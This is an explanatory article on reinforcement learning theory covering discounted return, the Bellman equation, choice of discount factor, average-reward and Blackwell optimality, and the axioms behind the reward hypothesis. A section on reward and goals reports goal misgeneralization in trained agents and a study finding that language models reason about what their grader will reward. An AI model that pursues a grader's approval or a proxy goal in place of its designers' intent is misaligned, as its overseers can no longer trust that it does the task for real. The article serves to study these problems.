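# Maximising discounted reward, and learning the reward from human preferences

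## The agent, its environment and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores of its behaviour, called rewards. The usual aim is to maximise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and video games, robot controllers and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks people want machines to do have no such score, so researchers often infer the reward from human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Both approaches use the same formal setting.

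### Observations, actions and histories

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, and sends back an action $a_t$. For a robot the observation might be a camera image and the action a set of motor voltages. For a chatbot they might be the user's latest message and the reply. The record of observations and actions so far is the history,

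$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and a whole run is a trajectory.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each available action after each possible history. The environment likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation after each history and action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each trajectory.

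The setup so far allows the agent to see only a small part of its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door may match many places, each calling for a different action, so the agent has to use what it saw earlier to work out where it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that in this general setting, no summary of the past simpler than the full history is always sufficient. This is awkward in practice because the history grows at every step. No history recurs within a run, so an agent that kept separate notes on each one could not reuse them during that run.

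Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the full state $s_t$ and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the chosen action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Any environment therefore becomes Markov if the whole history counts as the state, though this brings back the problem that histories never recur.

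In an intermediate case, the partially observable Markov decision process, a Markov state exists but the agent sees only observations that depend on it. If the agent knows how the environment works, it can keep a probability distribution over the hidden states and act optimally using that alone. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". The formulas below use states for brevity, but the same definitions work in the general setting with a history in place of each state.

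### Reward, return and value

Each action brings a reward $r_t$, a single number. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay; among other things, a value below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Chance plays a part in the environment and often in the policy too, so one policy can earn different returns on different runs. The standard objective is therefore an average. Find the policy that achieves

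$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces in the environment.

The objective comes from dynamic programming, the theory of decisions made in stages. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) ranked policies by their expected return because it makes no sense to maximise the return itself when outcomes are random. Sutton and Barto adopted this framework for agents that must learn by trial and error, and later papers usually start from the discounted form in their textbook.

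The value function of a policy, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy. In the general setting, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), bounded rewards and a finite set of actions guarantee that an optimal policy exists, although several policies may tie.

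### Computing a value, and the Bellman equation

Sutton and Barto have a running example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. All that matters about its situation is whether the battery is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic:

- A search earns 2. If the battery was high, the search leaves it high half the time and low half the time.
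- A search on a low battery strands the robot half the time. It then earns −3 instead of 2, and its rescuers recharge it.
- Waiting earns 1 and leaves the battery as it was.
- Recharging earns nothing and makes the battery high.

The robot starts with a high battery and works for three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, under the policy "search when high, wait when low". Only three trajectories are possible.

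| Battery at each step | Rewards | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high, high | 2, 2, 2 | 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 | 1/4 |
| high, high, low | 2, 2, 1 | 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 4.61 | 1/4 |
| high, low, low | 2, 1, 1 | 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71 | 1/2 |

The probability-weighted average is about 4.36, which is the policy's value from a high battery. A policy of searching at every battery level would be worth only 3.28.

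Listing trajectories soon becomes hopeless, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the run. It is easier to work backwards. With one step left, the policy is worth 2 on a high battery and 1 on a low one. With two steps left it is worth 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 3.35 on high and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on low. With three steps left, on high, it is worth 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 3.35 + ½ × 1.9), which is 4.36 again. Each stage of this calculation applies the Bellman equation:

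$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr].$$

The term $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. A state's value is thus the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. (In a task with a fixed end, as here, the number of steps left has to count as part of the state.)

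The equation works because the return is a sum, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The calculation therefore needs only one number for each possible next state, the expected return from that state. Rewards already collected are a fixed amount that no later action can change, so they don't affect the decision. Other objectives lack this property. Suppose the robot's owner cared only about the chance of ending the three steps with at least six cans. On the last step, with a low battery, the robot should gamble on a search if it has four cans in the bin, but the gamble is pointless if it has three, because six is then out of reach. The best action now depends on the can count as well as the battery level, so the state must include both.

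For the best achievable value, $v_*$, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr].$$

This is a version of Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions be optimal for the state it led to. In the example, "search when high, wait when low" is optimal from a high battery. From a low battery with three steps to go, the robot does better to recharge first, which is worth about 3.02 against 2.71 for waiting throughout, even though recharging earns nothing. An agent that knew $v_*$ would need to look only one step ahead to see this, since $v_*$ accounts for everything after that.

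In realistic problems, nobody can solve the equation exactly. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the computers of their day. Practical algorithms approximate a solution by estimating values from experience or adjusting the policy directly. The optimal policy is a standard for judging a trained agent, whose own policy may be quite different.

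### The reward, the designer's goal and what the agent pursues

The word "maximise" makes it easy to confuse the reward signal, the goal of the person who set up the task, and whatever the trained agent ends up pursuing. The objective involves only the first of these. It ranks policies by expected return, whether or not anyone wanted a high return or the agent has any representation of one.

A reward signal can miss the designer's goal. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it gets no better at escaping. Every escape has a return of exactly 1 however long it takes, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside would fix this. Sutton and Barto also note that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them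 and lose the game, so they would reward only the win. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this second mistake is common, and that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to get it.

An agent trained on a reward that correctly captures the goal can still learn to pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earned 10 and everything else earned 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same return in every training level, so maximising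 return did not favour the first over the second. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When it met a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and collected heavily negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward.

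What an agent pursues can also depend on the order of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on another shape. They then gave each agent a choice between pairs of objects, most of which it had not seen in training. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, in that a single score per object predicted which of the two it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first round persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. These are small networks in toy mazes, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems, but they show that two agents can end up with different preferences even when their last round of training used the same reward.

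Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. The argument is mainly about algorithms that adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin gets better at noticing trash and picking it up, but need not come to care about reward. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't refute this, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

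The essay also predicted that reward would probably not become the main goal of trained agents, which looks less secure now. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites evidence that versions of several leading language models, saved partway through training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward without special prompting. This does not refute Turner, because a model can think about its grader without making the grader's approval its main goal. It does mean that one has to examine the agent, not just its objective, to find out what it pursues.

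All of this takes the rewards as given. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it sits inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. In chess, the rules of the game provide the reward. For a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, saw no clear way to write a suitable reward as a function of the robot's sensors, so their method relies on a person who compares clips of behaviour. The mathematics of return and value is the same in both cases, but what it means to maximise the return depends on who or what supplies $r_t$, which the formal setting does not specify.

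## What the discount factor means and why it is there

Someone has to choose the discount factor $\gamma$, wherever the rewards come from, and that choice alone can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 3 now or a reward of 5 three steps later, and nothing else depends on the choice. The later reward is worth $5\gamma^3$ now, which is 3.645 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the agent should wait, but only 2.56 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so it should take the 3. The two options are equally good when $5\gamma^3 = 3$, at $\gamma \approx 0.843$.

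### The effective horizon

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so a small change in $\gamma$ near 1 changes the horizon a lot. An agent that earns 1 per step forever has a return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the same as it would earn in 10 steps without discounting.

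The weights shrink gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards from the eleventh onwards still carry about 35% of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a bound on what an agent loses by ignoring the distant future. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the rewards from step $\tau$ onwards add at most $\gamma^\tau r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound first falls below 0.1 at $\tau = 44$.

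### Part of the goal or part of the method

Only some of the reasons people give for discounting concern what the agent should achieve. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate these from the others by using two discount factors. One is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The other is a setting of the algorithm that searches for a policy, and can have a different value.

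The most common reason for discounting is to keep sums finite. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total, so they cannot be ranked by their totals. With $\gamma$ below 1, the return cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. Each time an algorithm applies the equation to its current estimates in every state, the largest error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the correct values from any starting guess. Both reasons are computational conveniences. An endless task gives no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.99, although the choice can change which policy is best.

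A chance that the task will end is a different reason to discount, because it is a fact about the environment. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that someone switches the can-collecting robot off for good. The robot collects the reward $t$ steps from now only if it is still running, which has probability $0.9^t$. The expected undiscounted sum of its rewards therefore equals its discounted return at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the effective horizon of ten steps is its expected working life. The owner here wants as many cans as possible, and the discounting comes from the risk of shutdown. This equivalence holds only if the risk is constant and the robot cannot influence it. If searching on a low battery makes a shutdown more likely, a single $\gamma$ may describe the risk inaccurately, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out.

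Discounting is part of the goal when someone really does prefer earlier rewards. If the rewards are money that could otherwise earn interest, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is the interest rate per step, about 5.3% at $\gamma = 0.95$. But even in economics, the case for discounting by a constant factor per step is weak. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) attributes its adoption to tractability. In many reinforcement learning tasks, nobody prefers earlier rewards. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the aim in almost all decision problems is to collect as much reward as possible over a long time, which is why researchers usually set $\gamma$ just below 1. Their evaluation practice is consistent with this. According to Dewanto and Gallagher,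 they typically train agents on discounted reward and then report the undiscounted total.

One reason to train on discounted reward is that it makes learning easier. Distant rewards depend on many chance events, so estimates of them are noisy. Jiang and colleagues tested how this affects planning in random environments with ten states and two actions. They estimated how each environment worked from a limited amount of data, computed the best policy for the estimated version, and scored that policy in the real one with a discount factor of 0.99. The best $\gamma$ for planning could be lower than 0.99, and it rose as the amount of data increased.

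Their explanation is overfitting. At $\gamma = 0$, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), the one that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the environment works. In environments of this size, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Having more candidates increases the risk of choosing one that looks good only because the estimates are wrong.

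In machine learning, a device that guards against overfitting by favouring simpler solutions is a regulariser. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for one family of methods this is more than an analogy. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount factor from the task's own $\gamma_e$ to $\gamma$ produces exactly the same estimates as keeping $\gamma_e$, rescaling the rewards and the step size, and adding the penalty

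$$\lambda \hat V(s)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{2\gamma},$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the estimated value. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives $\lambda = 0.05$. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero. In Amit and colleagues' experiments on a grid of 16 squares, it helped most when data were scarce and covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another.

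If $\gamma$ is only a learning device, it need not be the same in every state. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, trained a small neural network to pick a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The obvious way to train it, by minimising the error in the value estimates, failed. The discount factor multiplies one of the quantities that go into that error, so the network could lower the error without learning anything about the task, and it settled on nearly the same number everywhere. Training it to match rewards collected over several steps avoided this. The resulting agents beat a fixed $\gamma$ in simulated robot control and in a four-week trial on a recommender system at JD Logistics. (A varying discount can also be part of the goal, as in Silviu Pitis's axioms, which the next section takes up.)

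### Why the weights are geometric

If an agent really does prefer earlier reward, the classic reason for weighting reward by $\gamma^t$ is that any other weighting by delay makes the agent abandon its own plans.

Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at a delay of $k$ days the weight $1/(1+\kappa k)$, reproduces this pattern. With $\kappa = 1$, 100 dollars today has a discounted value of 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow has a value of 55, while 100 dollars in 30 days has a value of about 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days has a value of about 3.44.

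| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | wait for 110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | take 100 |

The person plans to wait for the later payment, but nine days before the first payment starts to prefer the earlier one, even though nothing has changed during the month except the time left. Under geometric discounting, the later payment is always worth $1.1\gamma$ times the earlier one, however far off both are. Someone with $\gamma$ above 0.909 therefore always prefers to wait, while someone with a lower $\gamma$ always prefers the earlier payment.

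The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced people's failure to keep to their plans to discounting by distance from the present instead of by calendar date. A person who cares more about champagne on a birthday than on other days can still plan consistently, because the birthday's date is fixed, while its distance from the present changes every day. Strotz proved that, when the discount depends on distance, people will keep to their original plan only if they discount at a constant rate. Those who discount in any other way, and know it, can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, or restrict themselves to plans they will follow. Strotz did not accept the constant rate as realistic without further argument.

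Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting changes as they age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to a reward at date $t$. The agent is time-consistent, meaning that it never revises its plan merely because time has passed, exactly when

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k,$$

for some positive number $\alpha_k$ at each age. In other words, the weights on the remaining future may all grow or shrink together, but their proportions must stay as they were at the start. If the weights depend only on delay, this forces the ratio of each weight to the next to be constant, which gives $\gamma^t$. If they may depend on the date, many other schemes pass. An agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed date and ignores all later ones is perfectly consistent.

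An agent that weights rewards on the current step and the next equally, and ignores later ones, is inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter give an example where such an agent gets nothing. At each step it can claim a one-off prize or wait, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent always prefers to claim the prize on the next step, so it waits for ever. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ claims the prize on the third step. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in the same inconsistent way, though Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward delay like this.

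Hyperbolic weights can also be consistent if the agent counts delay from a fixed starting date rather than from the present. Its best action then depends on the time as well as the state. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, found that earlier work on hyperbolic agents had overlooked this by using policies that ignored the time, and that time-dependent policies did better on Atari games. The usual convergence argument still fails for endless tasks, because the ratio of each hyperbolic weight to the previous one rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth and keeps approaching 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore use hyperbolic weights up to a chosen horizon and geometric weights after it.

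Time consistency is a good reason to prefer $\gamma^t$ to other ways of weighting rewards by delay, but it doesn't determine the value of $\gamma$ or give an agent without impatience a reason to discount at all.

### The case against discounting in endless tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting does not define a best policy for many important tasks. Richard Sutton, whose textbook made the discounted objective standard, is a co-author. Their argument is about continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, where a single run goes on indefinitely.

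It starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which compares policies state by state and so cannot rank two policies if each is better in some states and worse in others. This is not a problem when the agent can use any policy, because in a finite Markov decision process some policy is best in every state. In a large problem, however, the agent cannot store a separate action for every state. It has to use function approximation, such as a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states, which can represent only some policies. The policy that is best in every state is usually not among them. Usually, no representable policy is at least as good as all the other representable ones in every state either, in which case "the best representable policy" is undefined.

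In a toy example, the environment alternates between states A and B whatever the agent does. Action x gives a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B, while action y gives 0 in A and 2.1 in B. The ideal policy takes x in A and y in B, but suppose the agent's network cannot distinguish the states, so the agent must act the same way in both. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the choices compare as follows:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward per step |
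|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 10.53 | 9.47 | 1.00 |
| Always y | 9.95 | 11.05 | 1.05 |

Neither policy is better from both states, and choosing at random between x and y only gives values in between.

The natural fix is to average the values over states, which gives each policy a single score but requires choosing how to weight the states. Naik and colleagues reject weighting them by how likely the agent is to start there, because an agent in an endless task may never see its starting states again. They prefer to weight each state by the fraction of time the agent spends in it. In the example, that fraction is one half for each state, and the scores are 10 and 10.5, which are the average rewards, 1 and 1.05, multiplied by the effective horizon. The same happens for any $\gamma$, because if the starting state is drawn according to the agent's long-run frequencies, so is every later state,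 and the expected reward is the same at each step. Discounting therefore multiplies every policy's average reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and cannot change the ranking.

Naik and colleagues conclude that one should drop $\gamma$ from the objective and maximise the average reward directly:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

Ordinary discounted algorithms do not necessarily maximise average reward. Most choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, and that action can depend on $\gamma$. Schneckenreither gives the example of a robot that can repeatedly make either a short trip to a printer, which earns an average of 1 per step, or a longer mail round, which earns an average of 2 per step. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.803, a discounted agent always chooses the printer.

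The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than the argument establishes. Expected discounted return from the starting states is a good objective because it ranks all policies, whatever the network can represent. Dewanto and Gallagher state this objective for discounted methods that adjust a policy directly. The real objection is that it gives too much weight to early rewards in a task that never ends. An agent that starts in A would choose x to get the first reward and then earn 0.05 less per step, on average, for ever. Whether this is a mistake depends on why $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the task has a 10% chance of ending at each step, the first reward matters that much and x is the right choice. If somebody picked 0.9 to keep the sums finite, the agent is giving up reward without any benefit.

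### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Average reward has the weakness of ignoring anything temporary. A policy that wastes its first million steps and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly throughout. Schneckenreither compares a policy that earns 2, 0, 2, 0, … with one that earns 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 per step, although the first policy's running total is always equal or higher. In a task that ends, such as escaping from a maze, every policy that gets out has an average of zero if the time afterwards counts as an endless run of zero rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest sending the agent back to the start instead, so that the average covers repeated attempts. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defends discounting because a policy that reaches a rewarding state sooner has a higher discounted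 value.

Blackwell optimality, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, combines the merits of both objectives. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. To see why it works, split the discounted value of a policy into parts, for the common case where the average does not depend on the starting state:

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + b(s) + e_\gamma(s).$$

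The bias $b(s)$ is the extra reward the agent collects by starting in $s$, relative to its long-run average, and the remainder $e_\gamma(s)$ vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the first term is much larger than the others, so the policy with the highest average reward is best. Among policies with equal averages, the one with the highest bias is best, and if their biases are also equal, the remainder determines which is best. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore achieves the highest possible average reward without needlessly giving up reward early on.

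Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. The values of two fixed policies, as functions of $\gamma$, either coincide or cross only finitely many times. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, and the last interval extends up to 1. In the toy example, "always y" becomes the better policy from both states once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.952. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to language models and shows that, for any finite set of reasoning problems of limited length, there is a $\gamma$ below 1 at which discounting does not reduce the undiscounted reward.

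Choosing a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 is difficult because the threshold depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know. In a small navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of only about 0.83. But *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of $2^{n/3}$ for $n$ states, or about a million steps for 60 states. Computing a discounted optimal policy takes more computation as the effective horizon grows, and in October 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues still listed a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell optimal policies as an open problem. Learning from experience is even harder, because most algorithms that estimate discounted values become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

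Methods that maximise average reward don't require choosing $\gamma$, but without discounting, errors no longer shrink in the way that makes discounted values easy to compute. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), this is why the theory of learning values under average reward is less developed. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) nonetheless adopts Naik and colleagues' argument against discounting in continuing tasks, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites it as the reason its simulated sellers maximise average profit. Most deep reinforcement learning still uses a fixed discount factor, typically 0.99 or 0.995 according to Wang and colleagues.

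## Whether every goal can be written as a sum of rewards

Discounted reward and average reward are different ways of adding up rewards, and both assume that rewards can express the goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, in a 2004 formulation, is that any goal or purpose can sensibly be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

Every goal can trivially be written as a sum of rewards if a goal is just one particular policy, with a definite action for each state. A reward of +1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other makes the policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, mention this construction but ask for more. It requires a designer who already knows what to do in every state, and it may rank all the other policies badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations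 of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward's expected return to put all policies in the right order, because a robot in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy and the reward must also rank the imperfect ones that training might produce.

### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) turns the hypothesis into a precise mathematical statement. It treats a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, which specifies whether one distribution is better than, worse than or as good as another. The relation has to cover distributions as well as single histories because the same policy can lead to different histories by chance. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the distributions that the agent can bring about.

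A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action that followed it. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its distribution of histories is always at least as good as the other's. This definition works for tasks that end and for tasks that go on for ever. The hypothesis is then that every such goal has a reward and discount factor that rank policies the same way the goal does. The reward can depend only on the latest transition, which makes it a Markov reward, and the discount factor can differ from one transition to the next.

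Bowling and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which are much older than reinforcement learning.

### Four axioms and a utility function

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Here A, B and C stand for any distributions of outcomes.

- Completeness: either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. The owner of the can-collecting robot may be indifferent between a run that fetches four cans and a run that fetches three and waters a plant, but may not decline to compare them.
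- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who ranks a clean kitchen above a clean hall, and a clean hall above a clean porch, must rank the kitchen above the porch.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
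- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who ranks apple above banana above chocolate must, at some odds, find a gamble between apple and chocolate just as good as a certain banana.

People often violate independence. In a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of a million too. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas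 of Reinforcement Learning*, cite this problem to argue that the axiom rules out goals that are sensitive to risk. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by separating the goal from the behaviour, since a person can pursue a coherent goal badly.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the better distribution is always the one with the higher expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, one can construct $u$ by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any other outcome is as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, suppose an apple is the best outcome and chocolate is the worst. If getting a banana for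 sure is as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so one can multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them without changing the preferences they represent.

### Why the reward may still depend on the whole history

The theorem justifies the expectation in Sutton's hypothesis. It also provides a reward of sorts. If transition $t$ follows history $h$, let the reward be the resulting change in utility:

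$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Over a whole run these changes add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis, provided that the reward for a step can depend on everything before it.

For the owner who cares only whether the robot ends up with at least six cans, a search that brings in two cans earns 1 if the bin already held four or five, and 0 otherwise. The four axioms place no limit on how the reward depends on the past. A goal could require the agent to turn left after some histories and right after others, in any pattern, even when the current state is the same. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past, which the agent and an outside observer may both lack.

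### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom limits how the past can affect preferences about the future. Suppose the same transition $t$ comes before two possible histories, A and B. Under a Markov reward, $t$ adds the same amount to both and multiplies the difference between them by the discount factor:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, but it can refer to gambles. Moving the negative terms across shows that $u(t \cdot A) + \gamma(t)u(B)$ must equal $\gamma(t)u(A) + u(t \cdot B)$. If one divides both sums by $1 + \gamma(t)$, the weights in each add up to 1, so that each is the expected utility of a gamble. Bowling and colleagues' axiom of temporal γ-indifference requires the two gambles to be equally good:

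$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

This must hold for all A, B and $t$, with each $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, each gamble gives its two outcomes equal probability, and the axiom requires indifference between putting $t$ in front of A and putting it in front of B, even if one of these histories is much better than the other.

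Their Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function, a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that the empty history has utility 0, expected utility ranks the distributions correctly, and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

As a check, take $r(t) = 2$, $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, $u(A) = 10$ and $u(B) = 4$. Then $u(t \cdot A) = 2 + 5 = 7$ and $u(t \cdot B) = 2 + 2 = 4$. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The first gamble is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6, and the second is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

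To prove that the axioms imply the recursion, let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. The axiom then reduces to $u(t \cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, where the reward for a transition is the utility of a history containing only that transition. The algebra above proves the converse. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

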